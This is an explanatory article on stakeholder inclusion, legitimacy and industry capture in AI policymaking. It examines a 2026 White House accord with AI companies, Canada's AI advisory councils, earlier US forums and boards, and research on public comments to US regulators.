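# Who should have a seat in AI policymaking: stakeholder inclusion, public legitimacy and industry capture

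## What advisory seats, legitimacy and capture mean

Stakeholder inclusion in AI policymaking means giving stakeholders a part in making policy. A stakeholder is any person or organisation that a policy affects or that has an interest in its content, such as a company that builds AI models or a nurse whose hospital buys one. In September 2026 President Trump and leaders of companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The same month Sandra Grey, president of New Zealand's trade union federation, asked for working people to be at the centre of any decision about AI at work (NZCTU, *Workers must be at the centre of all AI policy*, 2026). In October the US think tank New America argued that worker and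 community organisations need the resources to engage where the key decisions happen (*Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy*, 2026).

Such requests assume that the technology industry captures its own regulation, and that the membership of an advisory body changes the quality of policy and the public's trust in it. Both are causal claims, and they are hard to test while people use "seat", "legitimate" and "captured" to mean different things.

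### The ways into policymaking

An outsider can influence a policy in five ways: by helping decide what it will be about, supplying facts, writing some of the text, objecting to it, or blocking it. Few forms of participation allow all five.

A standing advisory body is a council, committee or task force that a government sets up to advise it, without power to decide. A convening is a meeting or summit to which a government invites particular outsiders, who don't keep a seat afterwards. A drafting group works on the text of a code or standard. Public comment lets anyone write in about a proposal. In a negotiated agreement, the government and outsiders settle on terms that both accept. The table gives the usual case for each, but particular bodies have their own rules.

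| Way in | Set the agenda | Supply facts | Draft text | Object | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing advisory body | Partly, within the government's remit | Yes | Only its own recommendations | Yes | No |
| Convening | Rarely; the host picks the topics | Briefly | Rarely | In the room | No |
| Drafting group | Within its mandate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the group works by consensus |
| Public comment | Only if officials ask before they write a proposal | Yes | By suggesting wording | Yes | No |
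| Negotiated agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by refusing to sign |

Canada's new Artificial Intelligence and Labour Advisory Council is a standing body. At its first meeting, in 2026, the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE) asked the government to prohibit automated systems from making significant employment decisions, such as discipline and termination, and to ban facial and emotion recognition at work. It also wanted employers to consult unions before introducing AI. A union with a standing seat can raise these demands again at the next meeting and ask what became of them, but ministers don't have to act on them.

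A convening gives participants less time than an advisory seat does. allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* (2026) covers the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought governments, technology companies, academics and civil society together in Geneva for two days in July 2026. Participants in such an event get a hearing and some contacts. Whether they get anything more depends on what the host does afterwards.

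Public comment is open to far more people. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes the United States procedure, known as notice and comment, in which a federal agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone and must by law consider them before it issues the final rule. The agency can still read a comment, answer it and leave the rule unchanged. Parliamentary inquiries work in a similar way, but with a looser duty to consider what people submit. The Australian Services Union, for example, sent a federal committee on AI a submission calling for a "worker-first approach" (McNamara, 2026, *Worker union criticises ‘uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric’ AI rollout*). People with no formal way to take part can still write an open letter, though no official has to reply. About 80 civil society organisations, academics and other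 experts endorsed one, MAP-AI's *Centering human rights in AI governance*, in October 2026.

The negotiated agreement is at the other end of the range. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that the company leaders had drafted the principles in the September accord themselves (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Unlike a commenter, who responds to a text officials have already written, a signatory helps write the text and can refuse to sign it. Refusing blocks only the agreement, since the government can still try to pass a law.

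### Representatives, experts and lay citizens

Members also differ in whom they speak for. A representative member speaks for a group, such as a union's members or an industry's firms, while an independent expert speaks only for themselves. A lay citizen has neither a group's mandate nor special knowledge, and is included because the policy will affect ordinary people.

These differences determine what counts as a fault in a panel member. A union's representative is expected to favour the union's members, but the same partiality is a fault in an independent expert, and others on the panel may be unable to detect it. *Democrats stump for labor representation on Fed’s AI task force* (Bracken, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Kevin Warsh, chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, about its AI task force. They wanted the perspectives of the workforce on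 the panel, and they objected that three of its members had "direct financial ties to the AI industry". The first complaint concerns a missing representative and the second concerns the independence of existing members, so the Fed could address either without addressing the other.

Representation is also difficult because groups disagree internally. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that US unions like data centres for the construction work but dislike the prospect that AI will replace other jobs. A government that gives "labour" a single seat therefore has to choose, perhaps without noticing, between the electrician who wires a data centre and the clerk whose work AI may take over. Canada's council, with representatives of 12 unions, has more room for such differences, but nobody on it speaks for non-union workers unless the unions choose to.

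Lay citizens usually take part in policymaking through a citizens' assembly. Organisers choose residents by lot to resemble the population, and these residents study a question before making recommendations. The Citizens' Track on AI, an international campaign, wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance". The case for including lay citizens is that they have no constituency to please, but that also makes it hard to say to whom they answer.

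Members can use an advisory seat in different ways. Tran and colleagues borrow a distinction from the study of science policy between the issue advocate, who brings evidence that narrows the choice toward a favoured policy, and the honest broker, who brings evidence that widens it. An expert may act as an advocate by pushing one solution hard, and a union or company representative may act as a broker by raising an option that officials had not considered, though one might expect the opposite.

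### Three grounds for accepting a decision

A decision has legitimacy when people accept it as binding even though some of them would have decided otherwise. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished two grounds for that acceptance. With input legitimacy, people accept a decision because they, or someone who speaks for them, had a say in it. With output legitimacy, they accept it because it deals with their problem. Vivien Schmidt, in a 2013 article that also dealt with the European Union, added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process between input and output. It depends on whether decision-makers work competently and openly, answer for what they do and listen to outside interests.

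Canada's labour council is an attempt at input legitimacy. Members of the 12 unions have a reason to accept its advice, whatever that advice is, because their union has a seat on the council.

In September 2026, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right urged the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The dispute was over throughput legitimacy. The groups would probably not agree on what such a framework should contain, but they could agree that outsiders should be able to read it.

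Australian unions made an argument from output, which judges legitimacy by results. In *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation* (November 2026), their federation, the ACTU, welcomed a plan for mandatory rules and a regulator to enforce them. It cited a recent breach at Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, as "ample evidence" that AI companies cannot regulate themselves. One breach is thin support for so general a conclusion, but the argument about legitimacy is clear. On this view, self-regulation does not deserve acceptance because it fails to protect people, even if many unions had helped to design it.

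The three grounds can only partly substitute for one another. Schmidt argued that strong results can make up for thin participation, and wide participation for weak results, but that a good process makes up for neither weakness. A corrupt or biased process, however, can discredit both participation and results. A government that makes its AI policy mainly with companies has little input legitimacy, so it must rely on results. The results of a safety policy take years to show and are hard to see even then, because success means accidents that did not happen. In the meantime, critics can judge only who took part and what procedure was followed.

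### When influence becomes capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites as the seminal statement on the subject. Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit, because a few firms with much at stake push harder than many consumers who each have little at stake. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) adds that capture often works through expertise that regulators lack, power over the agenda, and the revolving door, which is the movement of people between government posts and jobs in the regulated industry. It need not involve corruption.

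If capture is the normal condition of regulation, the term does little to distinguish one case from another. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), therefore defined it more narrowly. Regulation is captured when industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns it away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest. A single lenient clause does not meet this definition, and neither does a government's preference for light rules if industry did not prompt it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguished weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation worse than it could be, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing both it and the agency.

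Carpenter turned the definition into a test with three parts, and whoever alleges capture has to meet all of them:

1. a defensible account of the public interest, which says what policy would have served the public;
2. evidence that policy shifted away from it and toward what the industry wanted;
3. evidence that the industry acted to bring about the shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

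If the lawmakers were right about the financial ties of all three members of the Fed's task force, those members had an opportunity, and perhaps a motive, to influence the Fed's policy for private benefit. The ties would not show what advice the public interest required, whether the policy changed, or whether those three people changed it. Industry members of a panel may lose the argument, or they may win it because they are right or because officials already agreed with them. For the same reason, a rule that matches an industry's wishes does not by itself establish capture, a point that Tran and colleagues take from Carpenter. The absence of industry members does not rule out capture either, since a company can make its case in private meetings or by hiring former officials.

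Charges of capture in AI policy come from opposite directions. Dickinson argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench the largest firms, which are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Yew and Judge, whose work Tran and colleagues summarise, argue that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight toward voluntary standards that favour AI firms. A critic could use the first argument to call a government captured for passing an AI law, or the second to call it captured for not passing one. Judging either charge requires a prior account of what the public needed.

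The test will leave some real capture unproved, because lobbyists do much of their work in private and people disagree in good faith about what the public interest in AI is. Information capture is especially hard to detect. It happens when someone gains influence by supplying more information, or more complex information, than regulators and other participants can check. An official influenced this way may be sincerely convinced, and the record will then show a reasoned decision. A failure to prove capture is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

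### Capture, the belief in capture, and good policy

Public debate tends to conflate three questions: whether an industry has captured its regulation, whether people believe it has, and whether the policy is good.

Perceived capture is the public's belief that an industry controls its regulation, whether or not it does. In *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*, the US advocacy group Public Citizen accused AI companies of publicly warning about the technology while "fighting to weaken or block critical safeguards". If the charge is accurate, it counts toward the third part of the test, industry action. But it doesn't establish whether the companies succeeded, and companies that fight a rule and lose have not achieved capture. The statement is better evidence that one organisation suspects capture. Surveys would be needed to find out what the wider public believes.

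Most combinations of membership, legitimacy, capture and policy quality are possible. A panel of company engineers may look captured to outsiders and still recommend a sound security standard. A balanced council may reassure the public while the important decisions are made elsewhere. Haste and ignorance can produce bad policy without any capture, and under weak capture a policy may still be worth having even though the industry has spoiled part of it.

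Public legitimacy and good policy require different remedies and different evidence. Adding a union member to a panel full of company people may reduce suspicion without changing the advice, and an official who resists the industry in private may improve the policy and get no credit. Opinion surveys can measure whether people see the process as legitimate, but judging the policy requires its results, or at least a comparison with what another policy would have done. An inquiry into capture has to examine the drafting history: what officials proposed before the companies spoke to them, what the companies asked for, and what the final text contained.

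## Who governments have appointed and invited

Tracing an industry's influence through the drafts of a policy requires knowing who took part. Governments publish this information unevenly. Canada's announcement of its national AI council names 13 people without giving their employers, and the most reliable record of who committed to the White House accord of September 2026 is a page of signatures. Even with a complete list, it is hard to count industry representatives, because some of the people on it are professors who also run companies.

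### Forums, a summit and a board, 2023–2024

In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, and three colleagues held nine AI Insight Forums with more than 150 outside participants, mostly behind closed doors. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came to the first one, as did Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year of federal spending on non-military AI research and left most questions of regulation to Senate committees. It did not lead to a broad AI law. Civil society groups, some of whose leaders had spoken at the forums, responded with a "shadow report" that accused the senators of neglecting the harms they had heard about.

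In November 2023, the British government hosted about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society at Bletchley Park for a summit on the safety of the most capable AI models. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks. Just before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and experts, including the British and American union federations, called it a missed opportunity that left out the workers and communities AI affects most. The summit still had lasting results. Britain set up a public institute to test models, now called the AI Security Institute. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio later chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, and other countries hosted further summits.

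In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security appointed 22 people to a standing AI Safety and Security Board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and airports. Thirteen were company executives. Ten of them led technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, and the other three led an airline, an oil company and a defence contractor. The other nine members were two elected officials, the White House science adviser, and six people from universities, think tanks and civil rights or technology groups. No union had a seat. In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, written with the board, on the responsibilities of developers, cloud providers and infrastructure operators. Two months later the incoming Trump administration ended the memberships of the department's advisory committees, including this board's.

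### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 has far fewer participants. Besides President Trump, six people signed it: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Five of their companies are frontier developers, which build the most capable AI models, and Nvidia sells the chips that most of those models run on. Altman was giving the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and Brockman, the company's president, signed in his place.

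Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four voluntary steps, each a check on the one before. First, the company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks and to models that break into outside systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent outside auditor assesses the controls again. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone below it. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law one day, but for now they create no legal duty.

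No union, consumer group, state government or company that mainly uses AI signed. Neither did Microsoft or Amazon, both of which had seats on the 2024 board. Rugaber and colleagues mention that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, and leading technology executives attended, and they mention nobody from a union or a consumer group, but their news story may not name everyone who was there. The absences matter because the agenda included local opposition to data centres. Trump said the executives had agreed to calm it by giving more money to schools or taking steps to cut energy costs. If so, the companies and the president decided what residents near data centres should receive, and no representative of those residents signed the result.

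The administration defends its approach on grounds of speed and incentives. Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office and now helps to lead the White House's AI work, told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that the worst course would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build rules on it that have unintended consequences. He and other officials also believe that outside audits and reports to corporate boards have serious consequences under securities law, comparable to government oversight. The reasoning seems to be that a company risks a lawsuit if it assures investors that its controls work when its own auditor has reported otherwise. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, gave a different defence of the accord, telling Rugaber and colleagues that it balances regulation with room for innovation, including in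 safety.

Critics replied that the companies control too much of the arrangement. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at Narayanan's university, doubted that it was wise to trust self-policing so much after several signatories had disclosed hacking incidents involving their models. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions.

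Pascal's point is a good answer to the argument from securities law, which protects people who buy securities. If a model breaks into a hospital's records and the developer's share price doesn't move, investors have little to sue over and the patients have no claim under that law. The administration has a stronger argument when it says that technical rules can go out of date, but that supports rules an agency can revise quickly and doesn't by itself favour letting companies write them. Not all the signatories regarded the matter as settled. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

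### The task force and the council it turned to

On the day of the signing, Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Clayton as its leader and, as other members, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Kupor. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) adds the vice president, the defence secretary, the Treasury secretary and Sacks, bringing the known membership to eight. They report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

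No member of the task force represents an outside group. Seven of the eight hold government office, and the eighth, Sacks, is a venture capitalist who was previously the White House's AI "czar". The US law that requires balance on advisory committees exempts groups made up wholly of federal officials, so a president can avoid the requirement by appointing only officials and letting them consult whom they like. According to Fortune, Trump promised outreach to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, a list that omits unions. Kupor told Curi that he would start with the energy, manufacturing, security and financial services industries, and that the committee would stay in close touch with the AI companies.

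A list of officials doesn't show where they disagree. Curi describes a split in which Wiles and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, have encouraged some oversight, including voluntary government reviews of new models, while Sacks and Michael worry that new regulation or a slowdown would reduce competition. An outsider with a good argument for oversight might therefore find an ally in government, but would have to know whom to ask for. A company with a Washington office is more likely to know that than a parents' group is.

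*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. The task force has 120 days, until the first half of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. At the same meeting, it commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a standing body of outside advisers. The study is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability".

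The choice of PCAST gives companies a role again. When the White House named the council's first 13 members in March 2026, all of them ran, had founded or had invested in companies. They included Zuckerberg, Huang, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, Larry Ellison of Oracle, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Only the physicist John Martinis was mainly an academic, and he had co-founded a quantum computing company. Sacks became co-chair. The council may have up to 24 members, so later appointments could have changed the balance. Unless they have, or some members stand aside, two people who signed the accord will help advise the government on how to hold developers accountable, and Sacks will sit on both the body that commissioned the advice and the one that gives it. Such members know from the inside how developers work, and an outside panel would have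 to learn it from them anyway, but nobody on the March list was there to dispute what they say.

On 3 December the task force's chairs met representatives of the six signatory companies. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, reports that they agreed on deadlines for four central goals of the accord. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December, and they committed to dates for setting up internal controls. This is an improvement because a reporter can check in January whether each company has an auditor. Wheeler's objection still applies, because each company hires its own auditor. The six companies also negotiated the timetable, while the consumer and religious groups on Trump's list were promised a hearing.

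### Canada's National Council on Artificial Intelligence

Three days after the accord, on 2 October, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, took the more conventional step of appointing a council. The official announcement, *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), names 12 members and a thirteenth who sits by virtue of his office. It says the council will give "independent, practical advice" on the national AI strategy, including faster adoption, "national champions" and computing infrastructure under Canadian control. Members will also advise on safety, protecting democracy and ensuring that all Canadians prosper from AI. Ministers and their departments remain accountable for the decisions.

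The government said it chose the members because understanding AI takes an increasingly wide range of expertise, and that it wanted thinkers, builders, researchers, entrepreneurs, investors, public servants and international experts. That list is sensible for much of the remit. *Carney picks big-name researchers and investors for new AI advisory council* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the strategy aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12 to 60 per cent by 2034. People who have built and financed companies know why firms put off buying new technology, but they have no comparable expertise in protecting democracy.

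The government could add that other groups have their own councils. BNN Bloomberg's *Carney will play active role in AI advisory council* (2026) counts the national council as at least the government's fourth on AI, after bodies that include the labour council and one on culture. Canadian Heritage's *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council* (2026) says the culture council will help the government and the creative sector navigate AI. But the councils are not equal, because Carney will help set the national council's agenda himself, with particular attention to areas where departments' mandates overlap. AI affects most departments, so many of the larger questions are likely to go to the national council, which has the prime minister's attention but no union representation.

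An open letter that October, AI by All's *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, asked Carney to change the membership. It argues that the council lacks expertise in the history of social policy, the effects of digital technology on young people's mental health, the environmental harms of AI and the ways inequality becomes entrenched. The government could fill those gaps by appointing professors in the four fields, but that would not meet the letter's demand for meaningful representation of civil society, labour, disability communities, youth, independent media, human rights organisations and others. The letter also asks for a separate process for Indigenous peoples, designed with First Nations, Inuit and Métis governments, arguing that they deal with Canada as nations and have rights under its constitution.

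The letter is right that no member has a mandate from any such group. But Carney's office promised independent advice, and a member who must report back to an organisation is less free to change his or her mind. Size is also a practical problem. Leaving aside the Indigenous process, the letter lists nine kinds of group. One seat for each would take the council from 13 members to 22, the size of the US homeland security board, where company executives still held most of the seats. The letter argues, however, that consultation after the main decisions have taken shape comes too late, and cites the government's 30-day "sprint" consultation of autumn 2025 as an effort that fell short.

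### Counting the same thirteen people twice

The official list of council members gives only names, so it doesn't show how much of the council comes from industry. *Federal government launches new national AI council* (Nichols, 2026) gives a current or former post for every member except Bengio. Hemmadi and BNN Bloomberg add a few more, including Bengio's at LawZero. One can use these posts to count the members by main employer, and then by financial ties to AI.

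Both totals depend on how members are classified. The employer count treats banks, investment firms and consultancies as companies. It lists retired members under their last main employer, and members with both a university post and a company under the university, as official biographies often do. The ties count ignores past jobs and includes only members who currently work for, own part of or manage money for an organisation that makes, sells or invests in AI for profit.

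| Member | Post | Main employer | Financial tie to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajay Agrawal | University of Toronto professor; co-founder of Intrepid Growth Partners | University | Yes: his firm runs an AI fund |
| Yoshua Bengio | Scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit AI safety laboratory | Research non-profit | None reported |
| Sanja Fidler | University of Toronto professor; chief executive of Veeda AI | University | Yes: she runs an AI company |
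| John Graham | Head of CPP Investments, which invests Canada's public pension money | Public fund | Yes: the fund invests in data centres |
| Gillian Hadfield | Johns Hopkins University professor of AI governance | University | None reported |
| Jordan Jacobs | Managing partner of Radical Ventures | Company | Yes: his firm invests in AI companies |
| Eric Lamarre | Special adviser at McKinsey, a consultancy | Company | Yes: McKinsey sells advice on AI |
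| Patrick Pichette | Head of the federal digital agency; former partner at Inovia Capital | Government | None reported |
| Valérie Pisano | Head of Mila, a non-profit AI research institute | Research non-profit | None reported |
| Thomas Pitfield | Senator; Carney's former principal secretary | Government | None reported |
| Jody Thomas | Former national security adviser | Government | None reported |
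| Louis Vachon | Former head of National Bank of Canada | Company | None reported |
| Michelle Zatlyn | Co-founder of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | Company | Yes: Cloudflare sells services for running AI models |

Four of the 13 (31 per cent) count as industry by main employer, and six (46 per cent) by financial tie. Only three people are in both groups, so the change is larger than the totals suggest. Vachon, a retired banker with no reported AI interest, counts by employer but not by financial tie. Agrawal, Fidler and Graham count only by financial tie, because their main employers are outside industry.

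Fidler is the hardest to classify. Hemmadi introduces her as the chief executive of Veeda AI, BNN Bloomberg as an associate professor of computer science, and Nichols as a former head of a laboratory at Nvidia. All three descriptions are accurate, but each would give a reader a different idea of whom she might favour. Agrawal, an economist who studies AI and co-founded a firm that invests in it, is similarly hard to classify. Counting both under their companies raises the employer figure to six, which equals the ties figure, but the two groups still differ because Vachon is in one and Graham in the other.

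The definition of a tie matters just as much. Counting only members whose main business is running or financing AI companies gives three: Fidler, Jacobs and Agrawal. A broader definition, under which the head of an AI research institute has an interest in seeing AI research funded, adds Pisano and Bengio to the six, for a total of eight. Industry's share of the council could therefore be reported as 23 per cent or 62 per cent, and neither figure is of much use without the definition used.

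Even the ties figure is probably a minimum, since it relies on press reports and not on a register of members' holdings. Pichette, for example, may have an uncounted tie to Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. His former firm, Inovia, helped to lead a 2025 funding round for Cohere, and partners who leave a venture firm often keep a share of its later profits. He has a tie only if he kept such a share and still holds it.

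A tie also matters more on some questions than on others. Radical Ventures was an early investor in Cohere and in Waabi, which makes self-driving technology, and the council will advise on fostering national champions. Jacobs has an obvious interest in which companies the government picks. His investments probably matter much less on the question of how to protect elections from faked videos. A council that published its members' holdings could ask them to stand aside on particular questions, instead of excluding investors entirely or trusting them on everything.

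By main employer, one of the eight members of Trump's task force, Sacks, comes from industry, but four made careers in technology companies or venture capital: Sacks, Kupor, Michael and the vice president, JD Vance. Capturing that would take a third count, of past careers. The Democratic lawmakers who objected to three members of the Federal Reserve's AI task force were counting by ties, and they might have found less to object to if they had counted by main employer or past career.

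### Companies that use AI

All these counts treat industry as a single group, and some large companies object to that. JPMorgan, General Motors and Pfizer, which use AI but do not build frontier models, say they too lack a voice in AI policy.

Their interests do differ from a developer's. If a bank's AI system wrongly turns down a loan, the bank wants the developer to share the liability, while the developer wants its contract to leave all of it with the bank. A car maker benefits if it can switch easily between competing AI models, but a developer with a large market share may prefer to make switching difficult. Companies using a model also want to hear quickly when it has caused problems elsewhere. On these points JPMorgan may be closer to a consumer group than to OpenAI, though it would probably side with other employers against the unions on employee monitoring.

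Governments have given a few seats to companies that are mainly customers for AI. Three of the 13 executives on the homeland security board came from an airline, an oil company and a defence contractor. No such company signed the White House accord. Kupor's plan to begin with energy, manufacturing, security and finance would reach JPMorgan and General Motors, but it doesn't mention drug makers. Canada's strategy depends on persuading ordinary businesses to adopt AI. Its council has two people who build or sell the technology, three who invest in it and one whose firm advises on it. Vachon is the only member from a company that is mainly a customer for AI, and he has retired from it.

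## Public comments and drafting groups open to all

When anyone can take part, JPMorgan and a parents' group can both comment, usually for free, and the government doesn't have to choose between them. But somebody has to find the time to notice the proposal, work out which clauses matter, write something an official can use and come back for the next draft. A company that expects a rule to cost it millions can employ people to do all of this. Murphy (2012), in *Role of Public Interest Organizations*, expects firms whose profits a rule threatens to pay for lawyers, scientists and lobbyists, which is Stigler's point about concentrated stakes applied to rulemaking. Rossi and Stack (2023) write that studies of US rulemaking consistently find public participation "deeply unrepresentative".

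### From proposed rule to final text

A US federal agency that wants to make a binding rule normally has to use notice and comment. The law also requires it to issue the final rule with a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose, as *Administrative Conference & Empirical Research* (2015), a law review article, sets out. In practice, an important rule goes through five steps:

1. The agency drafts a proposal. Lobbyists can talk to officials off the public record at this point. Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, describes two things they may try to do: change what the agency will propose, or stop it from proposing anything.
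2. The White House budget office reviews the draft. It reviews the rule again before the agency makes it final.
3. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and sets a deadline for comments, often 30 or 60 days away.
4. Anyone can send a comment, usually through the website regulations.gov, where others can read it. Courts expect the agency to answer significant comments, a duty whose legal basis Levin examined in a 2025 essay for the Yale Law Journal Forum.
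5. The agency publishes the final rule, which consists of the binding text and a preamble explaining the agency's choices. People whom the rule harms can then ask a court to strike it down.

Most members of the public who take part do so only at the fourth step, while an organisation with a legal department can work on all five. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined White House review of more than 1,500 rules and found that a rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied. It found no such pattern for public interest groups.

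The prospect of a lawsuit also affects what people write. Holm and Goodwin (2025) used text mining to compare the arguments in comments and found that individuals tend to send short mass comments, while organised interests fill the record with material for later litigation. An agency is more likely to lose in court for ignoring a firm's detailed objection than for ignoring a comment from someone who will never sue.

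### What commenters sent to US agencies about AI

Tran and colleagues' study of public comments on AI shows who supplies evidence at the fourth step. They searched the Federal Register for terms such as "large language model" and got 208 results. From these they kept 40 dockets (the public files on individual proposed rules or requests for information) at 10 agencies. Each docket had to be strongly related to AI and to have led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.

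These dockets had received 13,698 comments. The study excluded 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, because earlier research had found little substance in comments of that length. It also excluded files without readable text, supporting documents and copies of campaign letters. That left 2,664 comments, 19 per cent of the total. The study's main statistical table covers 26 dockets, so the other 14 seem to have had no comments left.

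Tran and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find the evidence in these comments by copying out each citation and the sentence it supported. In 101 documents that they had also marked up by hand, the model found 81 to 90 per cent of the citations and citing sentences, and 80 to 82 per cent of what it returned was correct. They then sorted 26,540 citations by type, using web addresses and citation formats where they could, and a second model and manual coding for the rest. Websites made up 54 per cent, research articles 20 per cent, government documents 19 per cent and legal sources 6 per cent.

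For comments of equal length, the table compares other commenters' rates with the rate for businesses, which is set at 1. A dash marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 | about 8 | – | – |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | – |
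| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | – | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Among comments of typical length, those from businesses had about four citations and those from universities had nearly ten. Universities mostly cited research, and government bodies relied heavily on government documents, while civil society organisations cited more of every type of source. Trade associations, many of which speak for businesses, cited laws and government documents much more often than firms did. A firm can leave the legal argument to its association, so counting the two separately understates what industry as a whole supplies.

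An earlier study of the food industry had led researchers to expect that businesses would cite themselves most. About half of the business comments cited something from the commenter's own organisation, but no type of commenter differed reliably from another in this respect. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations, including 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of the citations were to preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, compared with 39 per cent for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations.

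Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. Their data show that businesses don't overwhelm agencies with references, which officials can look up. But if a company describes how its own model behaved in testing and cites nothing, it gives the agency information that outsiders may be unable to check, and the study counts this as an absence of evidence. Businesses could therefore gain influence through information even with a low citation rate.

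The removal of short comments also limits the conclusion. Individuals wrote 8,327 of the 10,452 removed comments, which is 61 per cent of everything the agencies received. The writers of the other 2,125, nearly all of them form letters, are unknown. The comparison between businesses and other organisations probably still holds, since most of the missing comments came from neither. However, the finding that businesses supply no more evidence than others applies only to commenters who wrote at least two pages. A business comment would look rich in evidence beside the typical submission, which was a short note from a private person.

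Some of the discarded letters also contained evidence that citations can't measure. The paper reproduces two near-identical ones, from an artist in the animation industry and from the owner of a small company serving entertainment clients. Both wrote that AI developers had taken their work without consent or payment and now competed with them for clients. A researcher counting citations can reasonably treat these letters as duplicates, but an agency that wants to know whose livelihoods AI has damaged should count both writers.

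### How often comments change a rule

Tran and colleagues could not test whether the comments had any effect, because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation. Studies of other subjects give some idea. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on over 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and found that business commenters had important influence on the content of final rules, while other commenters did not. Business also had more influence when it made up a larger share of the commenters.

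The two studies cover different rules and measure different things, so businesses may win more even if they cite less. A firm can persuade an agency with its own estimate of what compliance would cost, or by showing that it is ready to sue. It may also ask for changes that are easier to grant. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center paper on rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues that commenters raised. Agencies made changes in more than half of the cases where commenters wanted only clearer wording, but in a significantly smaller share of those where the request was substantive. If firms make more of the small requests, that may explain part of their advantage.

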